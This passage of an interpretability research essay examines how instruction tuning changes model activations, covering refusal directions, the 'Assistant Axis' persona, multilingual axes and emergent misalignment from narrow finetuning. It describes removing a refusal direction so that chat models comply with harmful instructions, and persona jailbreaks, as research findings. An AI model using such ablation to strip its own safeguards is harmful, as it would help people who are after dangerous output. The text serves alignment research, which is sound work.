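- The model settles into one character.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A developer who wants helpful answers may need the model to add detail for some requests and leave it out for others, so one aim can require opposite changes. A direction can control refusal even if finetuning never altered the direction itself, because finetuning may only have changed when the model uses it. A model could play the same character in every conversation by using hundreds of separate features.

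### How a large change can have a faint average

Suppose that instruction tuning teaches a model $n$ separate things. Each one moves the activations by a vector $u_i$ of length 1 on $1/n$ of the inputs, and the $n$ directions are perpendicular. The mean activation difference then has length

$$\|\bar\delta\| = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right\| = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

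Each input's change has a squared length of 1, so the mean change accounts for only $1/n$ of the squared change. For $n = 25$, the mean change has a length of 0.2 and accounts for 4 per cent. This hypothetical example illustrates how a large, broad change can have a small average.

A narrow finetune that moved every activation by 0.2 in one direction would have a mean of the same length, although its total squared change would be 25 times smaller. The narrow mean would still be easier to read, because it would point exactly at the finetune's subject, while the broad mean would have a cosine of only 0.2 with each of its 25 directions. Rescaling the broad mean to a standard length, as ADL does, would not separate those directions, which may be one reason ADL found almost nothing readable in instruct models.

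Real changes probably overlap. If every pair of directions has a cosine of $c$, the share of the squared change in the mean becomes

$$\|\bar\delta\|^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c$$

With $n = 25$ and $c = 0.5$, the share rises from 4 to 52 per cent. The strength of the mean therefore depends heavily on how much the changes have in common, and we can't tell from a weak mean how many aims the data had.

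### One aim, or one style

Instruction-tuning data usually come from several collections. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) combines 52,002 requests answered by GPT-4, 55,793 examples of tasks such as classification and translation, and 15,011 human-written examples that include brainstorming and creative writing. Later stages of post-training add more goals. Du and colleagues list following instructions, being truthful, refusing harmful requests and adjusting the model's confidence.

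Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer some requests fully and refuse others. One could describe all of this as teaching it to respond as a good assistant would, but a description that covers every example doesn't predict what will change inside the model.

A more specific claim is that instruction tuning mostly changes style. Lin and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They found that base models and their aligned versions ranked next tokens almost identically at most positions in an answer. The aligned model's top-ranked token was usually among the base model's top five. The differences mostly involved stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, and were larger near the start of the answer. They also got base models to answer much like assistants, without any training, by putting a few well-styled examples and a system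 prompt before the request.

This is evidence that base models already have much of what an assistant needs, but it is weaker evidence that the change is small or unified. A base model given the start of the aligned model's answer can continue in the same style, which would make the two models look more alike later in the answer. A few different tokens can also matter a great deal, since the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" can determine everything that follows. Style may itself have several parts, because the chat-specific latents that researchers found with crosscoders include separate ones for jokes, summaries and the requested length of an answer.

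Alajrami and colleagues found a different hint that the training examples teach something in common. They damaged the instructions, for instance by shuffling, deleting or replacing a quarter of the words, and left the answers intact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2 per cent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks after training with every instruction damaged, and 63.0 per cent after training with clean instructions. Models may therefore learn something from the answers that doesn't depend on the exact request.

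However, the tests were not very sensitive to instruction tuning, so damaging the training data could not change the scores much. The base model already scored 64.5 per cent on the reasoning tasks. On a general knowledge test, the model scored 65.8 per cent before training, 65.8 after training on clean data and 66.0 after training on damaged data.

### Refusal and its directions

The idea that one direction can control a behaviour has its best-known support in work on refusal. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged a chat model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

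$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the component along $r$ from the activations at every layer and token made chat models comply much more often with 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had previously refused. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Later studies found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports several that can each control refusal and that barely affect one another when removed, although each additional direction was less effective. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, a different Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, may suppress the refusal while the model still represents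 the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of request that models refuse or don't fully answer. Some concern hate speech or crime, while others leave out necessary information or ask for something the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions for these categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

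Part of this puzzle has a simple geometric explanation. Suppose that two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, so that

$$u_2 = 0.5\,u_1 + 0.87\,w$$

where $w$ is perpendicular to $u_1$. Adding $u_2$ also adds half as much of $u_1$, so steering with either can trigger the same behaviour. But removing $u_1$ leaves 87 per cent of the length of $u_2$. Steering can therefore make several directions look like one, and removal can reveal that they are different.

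The removal results fit this account. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories, but the model still refused 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities, or that treated it as human. Almost perpendicular directions need another explanation. Later layers may turn both into the same kind of output. Joad and colleagues also measured steering at strengths where the model refused almost everything, so differences between the directions' effects would be hard to see.

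The paper also reports evidence that refusals in different categories have a common basis. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 categories reduced refusals broadly. Sparse autoencoder results suggest this is because the categories share a core of refusal latents, with additional latents for particular subjects and styles. Treating refusal as one direction is therefore a good approximation for making a model refuse more, but it doesn't describe well how the model represents its reasons for refusing.

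### How post-training changes refusal

The studies of refusal directions above examine finished chat models, so they don't show what post-training changed. Du and colleagues investigated this change by computing refusal directions for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version with supervised finetuning (SFT) only, and the full instruct model. They then used each direction on the instruct model. The table gives the share of 100 requests of each kind that the model refused.

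| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction hardly worked, and its cosine similarity with the other two was very low. The truthfulness direction, by contrast, stayed much the same after post-training. Post-training therefore changes some of the model's representations more than others.

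This is evidence against a shift shared by all texts. At a fixed layer and token position, subtracting the base model's refusal direction from the instruct model's gives

$$r_{\text{instruct}} - r_{\text{base}} = \bar\delta_{\text{harmful}} - \bar\delta_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $\bar\delta$ is the mean activation difference on that kind of request. If post-training moved all activations by the same vector, the right side would be zero and the refusal direction would not change. The low cosine therefore suggests that post-training moves activations differently on harmful and harmless requests. The comparison does require directions from the same layer and position, and Du and colleagues chose the most effective position and layer from many candidates. If their choices differed between models, some of the dissimilarity could come from that.

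The SFT model is the closest of the three to instruction tuning in the strict sense, and the evidence that one direction controls refusal is weaker for it than for the full instruct model. Removing the SFT model's own refusal direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 99 to 79 per cent, so most of the behaviour must have depended on something else. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, but the same direction had almost no effect on the full instruct model.

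Refusal also occurs before post-training. The base model refused 21 per cent of the harmful requests, counting answers that began with phrases such as "I can't" as refusals.

### The Assistant Axis

A model could have many directions for individual behaviours and still settle into one character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each instruct model to play 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and trickster, and averaged its activations over its answers in each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over the $K$ roles that it fully adopted:

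$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar h_{\text{role } k}$$

Subtracting one average from another always produces one vector, whether or not the assistant is a single thing. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most, provides better evidence. The leading direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the axis in each model's middle layer, and it ordered the roles similarly in all three models. The default assistant was almost at one end of this direction, near roles such as reviewer and analyst, but at intermediate positions on the next nine directions.

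The axis also affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. They then set a lower limit $\tau$ on how far activations could move away from the assistant end. With $v$ as the axis, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The method raises any activation below the limit to that limit and leaves the rest unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

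These results show that the axis is useful, but it may not capture everything about the assistant. It took between 4 and 19 components to explain 70 per cent of the variation among roles. On ordinary chat answers, the role components together explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues expect much of the rest to reflect the content and syntax of the answers, and say that a single linear direction probably misses some aspects of the assistant.

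### What existed before post-training

Lu and colleagues found nearly the same role components in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. However, they ran the base model on the instruct model's answers, so some of the similarity could come from both models processing the same text.

They also added the instruct models' axis to the activations of base Gemma and base Llama 3.1 70B. Steering towards the assistant end made the base models continue the phrase "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. The axis therefore already has a related meaning before post-training. Lu and colleagues infer that post-training builds the assistant mainly from helpful human characters and later adds other associations, such as being an AI.

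This could explain why the mean activation difference is faint even if instruction tuning has a single target. If the base model already represents helpful characters, post-training may mostly make one region of this space the default, without adding a new subject that ADL could detect. But the axis separates two ways the instruct model can behave, not the instruct model from its base. Testing the explanation would require the cosine between the axis and the mean activation difference, which Lu and colleagues do not report.

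Models also leave this default easily. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end while helping with code and writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. The models therefore have a usual character that they don't keep in every context.

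### An assistant with several versions

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. The cosine between the English axis and each of the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.621 despite its large share of web text.

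Noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two separate extractions of the English axis had a cosine of 0.969, and two of the Swahili axis had a cosine of 0.886. If the errors are independent, one can estimate the cosine without noise by dividing the measured value by the square root of the product of these two:

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41$$

Translation could matter more, because Yoo and colleagues used a language model to translate the prompts and did not have people check the translations. The model also fully adopted its roles in only 38 per cent of answers in low-resource languages, compared with 82 per cent in high-resource ones.

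In most languages, the words that best matched the axis were still connected with assistance, especially "recommendations" and "policies". Steering with either the English axis or the language's own axis also changed how often the model helped with harmful requests. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, using the language's own axis made the model give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis did. The model seems to have related versions of an assistant, and the large differences between their directions had only modest effects in this test.

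Even in one language, the assistant has several parts. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 4B as it answered emotional messages, played four characters and wrote stories. After filtering, the study found eight features in layer 9, five in layer 17 and two in layer 22 that made the model behave more like an assistant. Four in layer 9 could interrupt a role and bring back the full assistant, while others added a habit such as repeatedly offering help. The numbers depend on the dictionary and filters, but a single direction could not have all these separate effects.

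Danilov and colleagues also found that the model kept many assistant features while it played a character, but not when it wrote about a character in a story. This suggests a shared character more than a collection of unrelated habits. It also means that moving away from the assistant end of the axis does not necessarily switch the assistant off. Many features can contribute to one character, just as many latents can contribute to one kind of refusal.

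### Narrow data and a shared direction

In emergent misalignment, finetuning on narrow data changes a model's behaviour on many subjects. This would be hard to explain if narrow data always caused one limited change and broad data always caused many separate changes.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that different harmful datasets lead to the same internal direction. They compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and most of the directions they extracted had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on data in other formats and found the similarity didn't always hold.

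| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
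| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. These results rule out a single direction that works the same way for every harmful dataset, but models that learned from advice or conversation could still share one. Some of their similarity might come from the shared format, since rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46 without changing the meaning of the advice.

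In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found shared components as well as similar directions. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5 3B on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

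| Training data | Misaligned answers, normal model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three misalignment directions from answers written by the medical model, which could make the head rankings more alike, but that would not explain why replacing the heads reduced misalignment in newly written answers. The evidence for a shared mechanism is fairly good within this group of advice datasets.

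A shared direction may come from a representation the model already had. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had an instruct version of Qwen2.5 14B read the same answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Before any harmful finetuning, the differences in activations between the two prompts already overlapped across medicine, finance, sports and code. Removing these few shared directions throughout finetuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

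This resembles the account in which post-training selects an assistant from existing characters. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that their only effect is to spread bad advice to other subjects. Nadaf also started from an instruct model, so the directions could have formed during either pretraining or post-training.

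Li, Dai and colleagues doubt that a general evil character explains the misalignment. In their models, misalignment was worst on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the harmful training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and misbehaviour. Models that behaved badly because of an evil system prompt showed no consistent pattern of this kind. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations from before narrow finetuning could be used to predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. A character could still be involved if the model adopts it more readily on prompts that resemble the training data, so these results mainly count against the idea that the model adopts it equally on all prompts.

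*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, misalignment depended strongly on superficial properties of the data. Answer length mostly explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately.

If instruction tuning changes a wide range of behaviours, that doesn't prove it made equally many changes inside the model, because a few shared components can affect answers on many subjects. Two datasets can also both make a model misbehave through nearly perpendicular internal directions, so similar behaviour doesn't prove a shared internal change.

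### Measurements that would decide each claim

Researchers could test whether the data have one aim by training copies of a base model on separate parts of an instruction dataset, such as summaries, code and refusals, and testing every copy on all the parts. If the parts share an aim, training on most of them should improve performance on the others. The experiment also needs control copies trained on neutral answers in the chat format, because learning the format alone could produce some of this improvement.

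Comparing the first training update from each part would take less compute, but it could mislead because updates from any real text can share a component unrelated to what the training is meant to teach. Nadaf found that a first update on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers (cosine 0.0233) than one on insecure code did (0.0192).

The claim that all activations move by one vector has a direct test, which is the share of the squared change held by the mean:

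$$R = \frac{\|\bar\delta\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\delta(x_i)\|^2}$$

$R$ is 1 if every text has the same activation difference and 0 if the differences cancel completely. For $N$ unrelated directions of equal length, it would be about $1/N$, so the sample must be large. Researchers should measure $R$ between a base model and its SFT-only version, at every layer and on several kinds of text, and do the same for a cake model. A value near 1 for the cake model and near 0 for the SFT model would confirm that narrow and broad finetuning differ in this respect. If both values were low, the readable trace after narrow finetuning would have to be a small part of the change.

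To test whether a single direction controls a behaviour, researchers need to remove that direction, confirm that the behaviour disappears on new kinds of request, and then search for another direction that restores the behaviour. If they find one, more than one direction controls the behaviour. Running the test on the base, SFT and instruct versions of a model would show when a single controlling direction appears, which may be after instruction tuning, as Du and colleagues' refusal results suggest. The datasets collected in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) would allow a similar test of emergent misalignment. Of 41 datasets that earlier work reported to cause it, 30 pair good and bad answers to the same prompts, which makes it easier to separate misalignment from subject and format.

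Researchers could partly test whether a model has settled into one character by measuring its traits and its position among other characters across languages, subjects and long conversations. If it has, these measurements should vary little more between contexts than between repeated runs in the same context, and much less than between roles the model plays on request. Researchers should also run the test on the base model, with a few example answers in its prompt, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. If the base model is already about as consistent as the instruct model, instruction tuning may have determined which character appears without making it much more stable.
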